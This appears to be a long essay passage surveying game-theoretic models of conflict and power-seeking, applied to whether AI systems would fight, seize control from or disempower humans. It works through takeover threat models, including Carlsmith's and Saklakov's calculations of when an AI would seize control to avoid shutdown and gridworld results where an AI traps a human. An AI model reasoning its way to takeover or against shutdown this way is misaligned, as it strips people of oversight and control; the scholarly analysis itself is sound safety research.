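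If they fight now, the older neighbour expects 700 − 200 = 500 sacks and the younger expects 100. Both would prefer a permanent split of 60 sacks a season to the older and 40 to the younger, which would be worth 600 and 400. But next season the younger neighbour can demand 90 sacks a season. The older one will give in, because fighting will by then be worth only 100, the same as 10 sacks a season forever. The most the younger neighbour can offer to prevent an attack now is this season's entire harvest. That would give the older neighbour 100 sacks now and later harvests worth 90, or 190 in total, much less than the 500 expected from fighting. So the older neighbour attacks immediately.

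In Fearon's notation, with δ for the discount factor, p1 and p2 for the rising side's present and future chances of victory, and cB for the declining side's cost of war, this happens whenever

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

The declining side fights to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept, and it may do so even if it doesn't fear a later attack or doubt the other side's intentions. The younger neighbour could sincerely want the 60–40 split today and still have good reason to abandon it next season. A third party that could enforce the deal would solve the problem. The rising side might also solve it by giving away some of its new strength.

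A large advantage from striking first can have the same effect. Suppose that in the $100 example a surprise attack wins 75% of the time. Each side then expects $55 from attacking first, and no split of $100 can give both that much. The same difficulty arises when the thing being bargained over is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more. Powell (2006) later argued that all three kinds of case share the same basic mechanism.

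Whether trade with an AI changes the balance of power therefore depends on what the AI receives. Something it simply enjoys wouldn't change the balance, but computer chips might. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI with broadly human abilities and expects both kinds of failure to be especially likely. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to interpret their workings, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. In an online introduction to the paper, Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities to deal with shifts in power. A cap would keep p2 close to p1, but it would also mean giving up some of the benefits that make AI attractive to trade with.

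### What an AI would weigh up

Much earlier, Carl Shulman (2010) made a related point in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, arguing that these drives are less threatening when an AI might be able to defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to win and has less reason to try. In the illustration above, lowering the chance of victory from 80% to 60% makes the agent stop attacking altogether, so the danger falls by much more than that chance does.

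According to Shulman, how likely an AI is to attack depends on how it values cooperation compared with both successful and failed aggression. If we can't make an AI reliably safe, we might at least build one whose demands take few resources to satisfy. An agent that had no use for anything beyond 45 would get only 35 from certain victory, after losing 10 in the fight, and would prefer the trade worth 40. Shulman also suggests that people could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating and what it could get by force. That commitment would have to overcome the problem Fearon describes, since people who made it while weak might want to break it once they were stronger.

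The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, breaks the choice down further. An AI must be able to plan, and must care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be of use, before the question arises at all. It then compares its best "rogue" option, meaning an attempt to gain power in ways people didn't intend, with its best alternative. The comparison depends on its chance of success and on four attitudes:

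- satisfaction, or how good it finds the best alternative
- ambition, or how much it wants what success would bring
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way
- failure aversion, or how much it dislikes trying and failing

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live abroad under a false name, and she may go to prison if she fails. She might stay honest because she likes her job, objects to stealing, fears getting caught or would enjoy the money less on the run. An employer can influence her options as well as her motives, by improving security or raising her pay. Carlsmith thinks influencing both options and motives will remain useful with AI, and that researchers have focused too much on perfecting one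 or the other.

Adding the last two attitudes to the break-even formula raises the chance of victory the agent needs. If losing would leave it worse off by a further 30, perhaps because the winners would shut it down, that chance rises from 71% to 80%. If it also dislikes what fighting involves, and this dislike is equivalent to a loss of 15, the chance rises to 95%.

These protections weaken if an AI can take over easily and by many routes. Failure aversion hardly matters when failure is very unlikely, and an inhibition against violence, for example, matters less if the AI can find a non-violent route. The decision then depends only on whether the AI prefers having taken over to its best alternative, and even a modest use for power could make it prefer takeover. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power suggests the same. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent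 AI could be in this position if progress is very fast, but far from certain, because slightly weaker AIs will already exist and people may be using some of them to restrain it.

### Useful to a goal, but not pursued

Thorstad argues that neither the resource model nor Turner and colleagues' theorems can support the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity. Much of the argument depends on distinguishing three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would likely pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

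Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Money would help him with many goals, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may refuse to advance one at the expense of the rest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can reply that their agent's goal already includes everything it cares about, so no other concern would restrain it. That is correct within the model, but it means the result depends on how few things the agent cares about.

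Theorems 1 and 2 are about agents that don't care about the human region at all. Thorstad finds these theorems plausible and unsurprising, and compares such an agent's treatment of humans with his own treatment of coffee beans, which he grinds up every morning. Theorem 3 is about agents that care a little. Thorstad objects that nothing in the model explains why the weight on the human region should be low. The agent's designers choose the weight and could choose a high one, in which case the agent would move resources into the human region from elsewhere.

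The six-bit example suggests a limit to this objection. With a weight above 1, the agent put resources into the neighbour's region but changed 101 to 111, so a high weight on the wrong thing still overrides what the inhabitants want. Thorstad could fairly answer that an agent clever enough to run the universe should be able to find out that its neighbour likes 101, and that designers could tell it to care about that. In what he calls the wise fool problem, the theorists imagine agents intelligent enough to overpower humanity but give them minds too simple to represent the reasons against doing so.

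He also suggests simple repairs. A designer could make the agent averse to risk, or multiply the value of each act by the probability that humans would judge it not to be a moral catastrophe. If that probability were 5% for an attack worth 60 and 99% for a trade worth 40, the attack would score 3 and the trade 39.6. The repair works as long as the agent's estimate of human judgement stays accurate while it searches for high-scoring acts. Whether the estimate would stay accurate is an engineering question that the theorems don't settle.

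Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, focuses on Turner and colleagues' counting argument that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave, where it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same argument implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would treat the sheep-counting states as one because they are so alike. Thorstad sympathises with the latter view, but then we can learn little about what the agent will do by counting states.

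Thorstad also argues that training doesn't pick values at random. Most ways of reshuffling how much he values helping an old lady across the road, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her would make him a criminal, but it doesn't follow that he only narrowly avoided becoming one. He thinks the same applies to an AI that can learn about morality from reasonably good, if imperfect, training. He also offers evidence that current systems understand more than the theorists' examples suggest. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognise the problem, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it had the power.

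Carlsmith's analysis of easy takeover is the best available reply to Thorstad. Thorstad is right that an agent won't necessarily seek power just because power is useful, and other considerations can easily outweigh that usefulness when takeover is hard. But most of those considerations no longer apply if takeover is easy, so even a small preference for power is enough to motivate it. The bank robber's scruples are about robbery, and an agent with thousands of ways to get the money might find one that doesn't violate them.

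But the reply doesn't work against every scruple. Thorstad also says that most people would find ruling the world unappealing, and choosing a different way to gain control wouldn't remove that objection. The disagreement therefore comes down to whether trained AIs will object only to certain methods of taking control or to having control at all, which we can't determine from either family of theorems.

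### Leaving instead of fighting

All this assumes that the AI and humanity have to share Earth. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Alexey Potapov (2026) proposes that an AI might instead cooperate with people while it builds an independent industrial base in space, and then leave. Unlike Tipler, he treats this as gradual. The first machines on Mars, for example, could use local rock, ice and carbon dioxide for bulk materials while importing precision parts from Earth. Over decades or perhaps a century, they would make more of those parts themselves.

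Potapov builds on a model from Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026). In the model, an AI earns a reward of 1 at each step, but humans may shut it down. It can remove this risk permanently by seizing control for a one-time cost, and Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, submitting to humans is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 99 minus the cost. The AI should therefore seize control if the cost is below about 49. If the cost were 10, humans could remove its reason to do so by lowering the risk of shutdown to about 0.12% per step, as long as the AI believed them.

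Leaving Earth changes these quantities over time. At first the AI depends on Earth's factories, so war would do it great harm and cooperation would benefit it greatly. As it becomes more independent, humans lose the ability to shut it down, so it no longer needs to attack them to be safe. Potapov claims that such an AI would have less reason to fight both early on and later, but not that it would be benevolent.

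The argument about the early stage is convincing if the AI needs Earth's factories and isn't confident of capturing them intact. The argument about the later stage is more doubtful because, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued against Tipler, an AI that doesn't need Earth may still have a use for it. Independence removes the AI's fear of humans, but it also reduces the AI's losses from a war and makes trade with humans less valuable. Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, the value of trade falls from 40 to 5 and the losses from fighting fall from 10 to 2. The AI then needs only a 10% chance of victory to prefer fighting.

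Earth would be safer if extra resources were worth less and less to an AI that already had plenty. If the AI became so rich that the whole prize was worth only 5 to it, damage would reduce the value of certain victory to 3.5, and fighting would reduce it further to 1.5, so the AI would keep the trade worth 5. In the Bit Universe this never happens, because the thousandth 1 is worth as much as the first. Distance might also help, since a machine dismantling Earth can't also be mining a richer asteroid, but only until the AI had machines to spare.

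Potapov acknowledges that the plan also needs humans to cooperate, and that neither side may be able to promise cooperation credibly. While the AI still depends on Earth, it is like Fearon's rising neighbour, and humans are the side whose bargaining power is about to fall. Humans would have nothing to gain by striking early if they believed the AI would leave and never want anything of theirs, but if they expected it to come back for the sunlight, their best chance to stop it would be before it left.

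## Do agents with unrelated goals end up competing for power?

Two agents can want entirely different things and still get in each other's way. A farmer who breeds pigeons and a neighbour who grows pumpkins have no conflict until both need the same barn. Fearon's rivals disagree from the start about who should get the harvest, but if power is limited and helps with most goals, agents with no such disagreement might also become rivals. Testing this requires a measure of power that accounts for what other agents do, because the single-agent theorems assume an environment whose rules are fixed.

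### Power when others can act

In 2021 Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, proposed such a measure for Bayesian games. In a Bayesian game, each player first receives a type, which determines what that player wants. Everyone knows how likely each combination of types is, but each player sees only their own type. All players then choose actions at once, and each player's reward depends on that player's type and everyone's actions. A strategy is a rule that picks an action for each type, possibly at random.

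If σ is the list of everyone's strategies, player i's power is

POWER(i, σ) = the average, over i's possible types, of the highest expected reward that any action could bring i

where the other players keep to their strategies in σ. The formula doesn't use i's own strategy at all. It measures how well i could do against the others, even if i is currently doing something foolish.

In both the ditch-digging game and the boundary game, a farmer's POWER depends entirely on what the neighbour does. In the ditch-digging game, a farmer has POWER 3 if the neighbour digs, because the farmer can earn 3 by joining in. If the neighbour stays at home, the farmer can earn at most 1, so the farmer has POWER 1. In the boundary game, a farmer has POWER 4 if the neighbour respects the boundary and POWER 1 if the neighbour tries to seize the woodland. Each farmer has only one type, so there is nothing to average.

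### When one player's gain is another's loss

Stavrianos proved that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always total c, their POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

Matching pennies is an example. A and B each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, A wins 1 from B, and if they differ, B wins 1 from A, so the rewards always add up to 0. Suppose A always shows heads and B shows heads or tails with equal probability. A will break even on average whatever A does, so A's POWER is 0. B could win every round by always showing tails, so B's POWER is 1 even though B isn't doing this. The total POWER is 1. If both choose at random with equal probability, neither can do better than break even by changing strategy, so the total is 0. This is the game's only equilibrium. If both always show heads, the total is 2, because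 A is already winning every round and B could do so by switching to tails.

The proof starts with the players' expected rewards, which add up to c because the game is constant-sum. Each player's best action brings at least as much as their current strategy does, so the POWERs add up to at least c. Any excess over c is the total expected reward that players miss by not making best replies. The excess is zero only when every player is making a best reply for every type they might have, which is the definition of an equilibrium in a Bayesian game.

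Stavrianos used this as his first example of power-scarcity, his term for the tendency of one player's gain in power to come at another's expense. He suggested that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. In a constant-sum game, this is true of where perfect players end up, but the players' total power can rise before they get there. Suppose B always shows heads and A chooses at random, which makes the total 1. A notices B's habit and switches to always showing heads. A now wins every round but has become predictable, and the total rises to 2. If the players then take turns switching to whatever beats the other's last choice, the total stays at 2 forever.

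Total POWER is also a poor measure of how well off the players are. Two chess beginners can both have the power to win, because each makes mistakes that the other could exploit. If both learned to play perfectly, they would lose much of that power, but there would be no fewer wins to divide between them.

Two players can still ally against a third when the total is fixed, as with the heap of grain. Suppose three players each name one of the others as a partner. If two of them name each other, they get 3 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets 2. Once two players have named each other, neither can gain by switching, and the third can't change the outcome. This is therefore an equilibrium, with POWERs of 3, 3 and 0. These add up to the 6 that the players always share, so power is as scarce as it can be in this game.

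### When everyone wants the same thing

Common-payoff games, in which all players get the same reward, are the opposite extreme. The same combination of actions is best for every player, so they can all have the most POWER the game allows at the same time. Stavrianos suspected that in these games the players' POWERs add up to the sum of each player's best case.

This can't be true of every set of strategies. Suppose the two farmers pool their earnings and split them equally, so that each gets 3 if both dig the ditch, 1 if both stay at home and 0.5 if only one digs. If both are staying at home, each has POWER 1, because digging alone would reduce their payoff to 0.5. The best case for each is 3. Having the same interests removes any reason to fight, but the farmers may still never dig the ditch.

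Most games are somewhere between these limits. A rough way to place them is to compare the highest total reward the players can reach together with the sum of the highest rewards each could get separately. In the boundary game, the highest total is 6, but each farmer could separately get 4, which adds up to 8, so the total falls short by 2. In the original ditch game, both figures are 6, so nobody has to give anything up.

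As players get smarter, their total POWER falls in the woodland game and rises in the ditch game. In the woodland game, the farmers' POWERs add up to 8 if both respect the boundary, but only 2 once both try to seize the woodland, as they do in equilibrium. In the ditch game, if two farmers who have been staying at home work out that they should both dig, their total POWER rises from 2 to 6. So the constant-sum theorem doesn't tell us whether agents with unrelated goals will compete, because unrelated goals are not the same as opposed goals, and a game between agents who have them could be close to either limit.

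### A human who learns first

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) studied this question experimentally in *Instrumental convergence*. Their agents live in gridworlds, small boards where an agent can move one cell at a time or stay put. One agent, H, stands for a human and the other, A, for a powerful AI. A game may have several equilibria, and an agent's POWER may differ between them, so Harris and simonsdsuo couldn't just assume that both agents play optimally. Instead, they had the agents learn in turn.

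First, they draw a random reward function for the human and compute the human's best policy while the AI moves at random. This represents people learning to live in a world where nobody has yet built a powerful AI. They then freeze the human's policy, draw a reward function for the AI and compute the AI's best policy against that human. Finally, they compute each agent's expected reward from every starting position when both follow these policies. An agent's POWER at a position is its expected reward from there, averaged over many pairs of reward functions and adjusted in the same way as for a single agent.

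The agents learn in this order because an AI might learn so much faster than people that their behavior would seem fixed from its point of view. Only the AI's policy is optimal by the end, so the human's POWER measures how well people would do if they kept their old habits in a world that an AI had learned to exploit.

The smallest board is a 3 × 3 grid. The agents can pass through each other and occupy the same cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states, each a pair of positions. Each agent's reward in each joint state is a random number between 0 and 1.

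If the two agents have identical reward functions, their POWERs are also identical, because they always receive the same reward at the same moment. The human's POWER is higher when either agent is in the centre, where the most moves are available, but the AI's position matters slightly more. The human's POWER is 0.9139 with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner, and 0.9206 when they swap places. Harris and simonsdsuo explain this as the human trusting the AI to look after their shared interests better than the human could. That is reasonable given the order of learning, because the AI planned around the human's actual habits, whereas the human planned for an AI that moved at random.

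If the reward functions are independent, meaning that one agent's goals give no information about the other's, the human still does best in the centre but now does worse when the AI is there. The correlation between the two agents' POWERs across the 81 states is about −0.5, where −1 would mean they were perfectly opposed. Independent goals are enough to make positions that are useful to one agent tend to be bad for the other, which Harris and simonsdsuo call instrumental misalignment by default.

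The conflict is rather one-sided. The AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human is, apparently because the AI can exploit the human's fixed policy almost perfectly from anywhere. So on this board the AI would gain almost nothing by driving the human into a corner, while the human would benefit from confining the AI.

The two agents have unrelated goals and can walk through each other, but they still conflict because each agent's rewards depend on both agents' positions. When the AI takes a step, it changes the value to the human of every cell the human might move to. If each agent cared only about its own position, the human's POWER would depend only on the human's cell and the AI's only on the AI's cell, so the correlation between them across all 81 combinations of positions would be exactly zero.

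Harris and simonsdsuo also measured how correlated the agents' rewards must be to remove the conflict. They gave the agents identical reward functions with some probability and independent ones otherwise, so this probability equals the correlation between the agents' rewards. The agents' POWERs stopped being negatively correlated when it reached about 0.2.

This doesn't mean that an AI need only care a little about what people want, because a correlation of 0.2 here means a one-in-five chance that the AI's goals are exactly the human's and a four-in-five chance that they are unrelated. Averaging over the two cases brings the correlation between POWERs to zero, but when the goals are unrelated, the conflict is as strong as before. Harris and simonsdsuo note that the result depends strongly on how they mixed the two cases. They also warn that a correlation can hide a disaster, since two sets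 of rewards may agree almost everywhere while the AI's favourite state is one of the human's worst.

### A maze with a dead end

The larger board is a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 961 joint states. From here on, the agents' goals are all independent. In one pair of experiments the agents have a discount factor of 0.1, so they care about little beyond the next step or two, and in another they have a discount factor of 0.99. Harris and simonsdsuo ran each experiment with and without a rule that forbids the agents from occupying the same cell, which leaves 930 states and lets one agent block the other.

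The correlations between the agents' POWERs were as follows:

| Discount factor | Agents can overlap | Overlap forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Short-sighted agents do best at junctions, where they have several moves available. When the agents can share a cell, the human also does better if the AI has few moves. For example, with the human in one cell, the human's POWER is 0.680 if the AI is in an adjacent corridor cell and 0.653 if it is at a more distant junction. When the agents can't share a cell, the human does worse with the AI in the corridor (0.640) than at the junction (0.651), because the adjacent AI blocks the human's path.

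Because of the physical obstacle, the AI also loses POWER when the human is next to it, so both agents now benefit from keeping apart. Harris and simonsdsuo describe them as collaborating to avoid each other. The agents' interests are less opposed as a result, but they aren't allies, since neither does anything for the other beyond staying away.

For far-sighted agents, forbidding the AI and the human from occupying the same cell makes the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner. If the human is in either of two cells there and the AI is close enough to reach the exit first, the AI can trap the human inside. The AI's POWER is highest in exactly these states, and the human's is much lower there than in the rest of the maze. The AI does not aim to harm the human, but its rewards depend on both agents' positions, so being able to keep the human in one place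 presumably gives it another way to reach joint states with high reward.

The AI needs patience to benefit from this, because even in the states where its POWER is highest, it is two steps away from being able to block the exit. An agent with a discount factor of 0.1 values a reward two steps away at 1% of an immediate one, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values it at 98%. When Harris and simonsdsuo tried different discount factors, they were surprised to see signs of the trap appear quite suddenly somewhere above 0.9, though they don't give figures for this. Patience can also support cooperation, but only if the other agent can respond to how it is treated, which the human in this setup can't do.

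The table doesn't support a general claim that far-sighted agents compete more. When overlap is allowed, the patient agents are less opposed than the impatient ones, and when it is forbidden, the correlations are the same. For a patient agent alone in this maze, POWER is concentrated in a few central cells, but two agents don't have to compete for those cells if both can occupy them. Patient agents are more opposed when overlap is forbidden because one can then shut the other in.

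The correlation also weights all states equally, even those the agents would rarely be in. The trap involves only a handful of the 930 states and would pose little danger to a human who never entered the corridor, but a human whose favourite cell was at the far end might spend most of the game shut inside.

### What the grids leave out

These results depend heavily on the human's inability to adapt. A person who got trapped in the same corridor every day would eventually stop going there, but the frozen human keeps following a policy suited to an AI that moves randomly. The choice of random movement also matters. In early tests, Harris and simonsdsuo found that humans who learned alongside an AI with a fixed, predictable routine were usually easier to exploit later.

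An AI in this model also has no use for promises or threats, because the frozen human can't respond to them or make any. When agents can respond to each other, giving up options can be an advantage. Suppose a seller would accept anything over $5,000 for a car, and a buyer willing to pay up to $10,000 makes a binding public commitment never to go above $5,100. The buyer now has fewer options but will probably get a better price.

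The agents also can't tell each other what they want. The AI doesn't need to ask, because it fully knows the human's policy when it plans. The human planned without considering that a powerful AI might exist. Uncertainty could make real agents behave worse than these. For example, two builders who want exactly the same house might each hoard timber if neither could tell what the other was planning.

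The most important omission for the question of alliances is that the agents can't produce anything together. The maze has no cell that opens only when both push, and neither agent can make the maze larger. A small change reverses the result. Suppose two agents with independent goals live on an island where each can settle in either of two places, and a bridge would give both of them a third. If each cares only about where it ends up itself, and there is room for both everywhere, each has POWER 2/3 without the bridge and 3/4 with it. Their goals are as unrelated as those of the agents in the maze, but their POWERs rise together, with a correlation of +1.

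Some competition doesn't necessarily undo this. Suppose the place across the bridge has room for only one, and the AI always gets there first. The AI will want that place a third of the time, leaving the human two places to choose from. The rest of the time, the human can choose from all three. This gives the human a POWER of about 0.72, which is less than the AI's 0.75 but still more than either would have without the bridge. Harris and simonsdsuo mention a similar case, in which two friends play the building game Minecraft. Both may gain from what they build together, even though a block of gold that one mines is no longer there for the other.

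With only two agents, alliances against a third are also impossible. A trapped human can't call for help, and two humans can't guard the corridor for each other.

The experiments show that instrumental misalignment by default can occur, meaning that independent goals can be enough to give agents opposed interests, even on a board of nine cells. They don't establish how common such environments are. Harris and simonsdsuo ran hundreds of experiments and describe only a few. They call their conclusions anecdotal, though they think the effect is fairly robust and would be pleased to be wrong. Gladstone AI, the company Harris co-founded, later released the software, which can reproduce all the figures, and described the results as suggestive and early. Tarsney argues that, in general, results resting on substantial assumptions about the environment can give only limited support to a thesis about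 a wide range of situations, and that applies here.

### Helping one person at another's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent experiments with an AI assistant that serves one user in a space shared with a bystander. In the paper's example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This makes it increasingly hard for the rest of the team to meet, even though the assistant has no goal of hindering them.

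Empowerment measures how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens next. Suppose a bystander picks one of two doors with equal probability, and the doors lead to different rooms. The choice determines which room the bystander ends up in, so it carries one bit of information. If an assistant leaves a box in front of one door, so that the bystander ends up in the same room either way, the bystander's empowerment falls to zero. The assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over a run, with later steps discounted, is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

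Empowerment measures influence, so it can give a misleading picture of dependence on others. A villager whose neighbour delivers bread every morning, whatever the villager does, has less influence over breakfast than one who must bake or go hungry. The first villager therefore has less empowerment over breakfast, even if the bread is excellent and the neighbour will never stop bringing it. But if the neighbour might stop, the lower empowerment reflects a real weakness in the villager's position that the amount of bread doesn't show.

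Yang and colleagues prove that an assistant will disempower the bystander if it helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough that the bystander's losses outweigh its other gains. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the assistant takes ten more such actions than the reference assistant would, and the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits from each. The bystander is then worse off unless other changes bring a gain of at least 2 bits. This result is little more than adding up gains and losses, and the more interesting question is how often assistants behave this way.

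Yang and colleagues generated many gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal cell, and whenever one of them gets there, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant can move boxes into or out of their way. They trained the assistant without telling it anyone's goals. In the standard case, they rewarded it for increasing the user's empowerment. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions. The definition counts any loss, however small, so these percentages don't show how much empowerment the bystander lost.

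The rate varied greatly with what Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to maximise, even when the layouts stayed the same, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. So a cramped environment doesn't determine the outcome by itself. Yang and colleagues mention, but don't study, the possibility of giving the bystander's empowerment some weight in the assistant's objective. If moving a box raised the user's empowerment by 1 bit and lowered the bystander's by 2, any weight above one half would make the assistant leave the box alone.

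Like Harris and simonsdsuo, they keep the humans' policies fixed, so the bystander never learns to respond to the assistant. They acknowledge that this is not an equilibrium analysis. A real colleague who found the meeting room taken every morning might complain, start booking earlier or get an assistant too.

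## When is a tie to others worth its cost?

The gridworld agents couldn't produce anything together, so the most one could do for another was keep out of its way. In *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, Jackson and Wolinsky (1996) studied a much friendlier setting, the connections model, in which every link benefits both agents it joins and nobody can steal, cheat or attack. Selfish agents may still end up alone, because maintaining a link also subtracts from their payoffs.

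The agents might be farmers who pass on useful news. News from a direct contact is worth δ, a number between 0 and 1. News that comes through one intermediary is worth δ², news that comes through two is worth δ³, and so on, because it gets more garbled at each step. (Here δ is a decay factor and has nothing to do with discounting the future.) Each link costs c to each of the two farmers it joins. A farmer's payoff is therefore

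payoff = the sum of δ^d over everyone the farmer can reach − c × the number of the farmer's own links

where d is the number of links on the shortest route to each person. News is also unlike grain in that a farmer still has it after giving it away, so one contact's gain is not another's loss.

### Five agents

A network is efficient if it maximizes the agents' total payoff. With a decay factor of 0.8, a direct link to a stranger brings 0.8, but a direct link to a friend's friend adds only 0.16, because the indirect connection was already worth 0.64. If links cost less than 0.16, any two unlinked agents would both gain by linking, so the complete network, in which everyone is linked to everyone else, is efficient. Above that cost, it is better to rely on intermediaries. The best way to do so is a star, in which one agent, the hub, is linked to each of the others and there are no other links.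 A star connects everyone with as few links as possible and keeps them all within two steps of one another.

Jackson and Wolinsky prove that, for n agents with link cost c and decay factor δ, the complete network is efficient when c is below δ − δ², the star is efficient when c is between δ − δ² and δ + (n − 2)δ²/2, and having no links is efficient when c is higher. For five agents with a decay factor of 0.8, the two boundaries are 0.16 and 1.76.

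| Cost of a link to each side | Complete network, total | Star, total | Hub of the star | Each outer agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.00 | 13.28 | 2.80 | 2.62 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 10.08 | 1.20 | 2.22 |
| 1.0 | −4.00 | 6.08 | −0.80 | 1.72 |
| 2.0 | −24.00 | −1.92 | −4.80 | 0.72 |

### Why the hub cuts its links

Agents may not build the efficient network. In the connections model, two agents must both agree to form a link, but either can end it. Jackson and Wolinsky call a network pairwise stable if no agent would gain by cutting one of its own links, and no two unlinked agents could add a link that made one better off without making the other worse off.

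At a cost of 1.0 per link, the star fails this test. An outer agent bears the cost of one link and hears from four people. The hub bears the cost of four links, and each brings it 0.8 worth of news from one person. Cutting one link reduces the hub's loss from 0.8 to 0.6, and it can keep cutting until it has no links and no loss. Everyone then gets 0, although the star was worth 6.08 in total.

Jackson and Wolinsky prove that when the cost of a link, c, is greater than the decay factor, δ, every agent with any links in a stable network must have at least two. With five agents and a decay factor of 0.8, an agent with two or more links can drop one and still reach everybody by a longer route, losing at most 0.52 in news. So if links cost more than 0.8, the only stable outcome is that all five stay isolated, even though the star would be better for them as a group at any cost up to 1.76.

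When a tie costs between 0.16 and 0.8, the star is stable, but the agents might not form it. At a cost of 0.5, a circle of five agents is also stable, with a total payoff of 9.4, compared with 10.08 for the star.

The outer agents can remedy this by paying the hub. If each pays it 0.5 at a link cost of 1.0, the hub earns 1.2, the others earn 1.22 each, and no agent wants to cut a link. But payments can't get the network started. The first link costs its two agents 2.0 in total and brings them 1.6, so no payment between them can make it worthwhile for both. The network produces a net gain only once it has a third member, when three agents in a line earn 0.48 in total. Either someone has to accept a loss until then, or all three have to agree at once.

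Payments also give the hub bargaining power, which others may spend resources to escape. In an example from Jackson and Wolinsky, three agents form a line and bargain so that both sides gain equally from each link. With a decay factor of 0.8 and a cost of 0.3, the two ends each pay the middle agent about 0.21, leaving each end with 0.93 and the middle agent with 1.43. The ends do better by linking to each other directly, which gives all three agents 1.00. This extra link serves mainly to stop the payments, and it reduces the total from 3.28 to 3.00.

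Jackson and Wolinsky prove that no rule for sharing output can always avoid this conflict if it doesn't depend on agents' names and gives each connected group exactly what it produces. Suppose two linked agents produce 1, three in a line produce 1.1, and three in a triangle produce 1. Each agent in a linked pair gets 0.5, so the middle agent in the line must get at least 0.5 or it will drop one of its neighbours. That leaves at most 0.3 for each end, and the ends will prefer a triangle, where everyone gets a third. Splitting the total equally among all agents, including any with no links, would solve the problem, because an agent could then gain only by raising the total. However, this would require someone with the authority to take output from the agents who produce it and give it to those who produce nothing.

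Agents can also form too many ties. In a second model from Jackson and Wolinsky, researchers divide their time equally among their joint papers, so a new co-author takes time from the old ones. Four researchers do best in two separate pairs, where each earns a payoff of 3. If a researcher from one pair also starts a paper with a researcher from the other, those two rise to 3.25 and their original partners fall to 2. The only stable arrangement is for all four to write with one another, where each earns 2.33. The researchers add too many co-authors because they ignore the loss to their existing partners. This differs from the case of the hub with the expensive links, which ignores a benefit to its contacts.

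### When one side pays

Some ties can be formed without the other side's consent. A trading partnership requires both partners to agree, but anyone can link to another website on their own (Jackson, 2003, *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*). In *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation*, Bala and Goyal (2000) assume that whoever starts a link pays its whole cost. Each agent can then choose its links alone, so Bala and Goyal can use Nash equilibrium instead of pairwise stability.

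This can make the star stable without lowering the cost of links. Suppose a link still costs 2.0 in total, but the outer agents pay all of it and news still travels both ways. Each outer agent earns 2.72 − 2.0 = 0.72, and the hub earns 3.2 without paying for anything. The total is still 6.08, but the hub now has no reason to leave, and an outer agent that left would lose 0.72. *A Unifying Model of Strategic Network Formation* (Olaizola and Valenciano, 2015) restates Bala and Goyal's general result that a star paid for by its outer members can be an equilibrium at link costs up to δ + (n − 2)δ², or 2.72 here. If the hub had to pay, it would spend 2.0 on each link for 0.8 worth of news and would cut its links as before.

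Isolation is also still an equilibrium whenever a link costs more than 0.8, because the first agent to form one would get news from only one person. As in the ditch-digging game, an optimal agent's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Charoensook (2022) argues in *On Efficiency and Stability in Two-way Flow Network with Small Decay* that stability and efficiency don't conflict in Bala and Goyal's model when news loses little value along the way, because every agent who receives a link passes news on efficiently. This result doesn't help agents who haven't formed any links.

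Which network forms also depends on who receives the news. Galeotti (2005), in *On Social and Economic Networks*, describes Bala and Goyal's results for news that doesn't decay, looking only at equilibria where each agent's choice is its single best reply. If only the paying side receives news, the agents form either no network or a wheel, in which each pays for one link to the next and everyone's news reaches everyone else. In an earlier working paper, *Self-Organization in Communication Networks* (1997), Bala and Goyal prove that agents who keep adjusting their links always end up with one of these two. If both sides receive news, the agents form either no network or a star whose hub pays for every link. Outer agents don't pay because, without decay, a link to any other member would serve them equally well, so linking to the hub isn't their single best reply.

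Most real ties probably fall somewhere between needing full consent and needing none. In Olaizola and Valenciano's model, a link that only one side supports carries less than a link that both support. In the five-agent example, with a cost of 1.0 to each supporter, outer agents will keep supporting one-sided links to the hub as long as direct news over such a link is worth at least about 0.43, compared with 0.8 over a link that both support. A hub can therefore be fairly uncooperative before its contacts drop their links to it.

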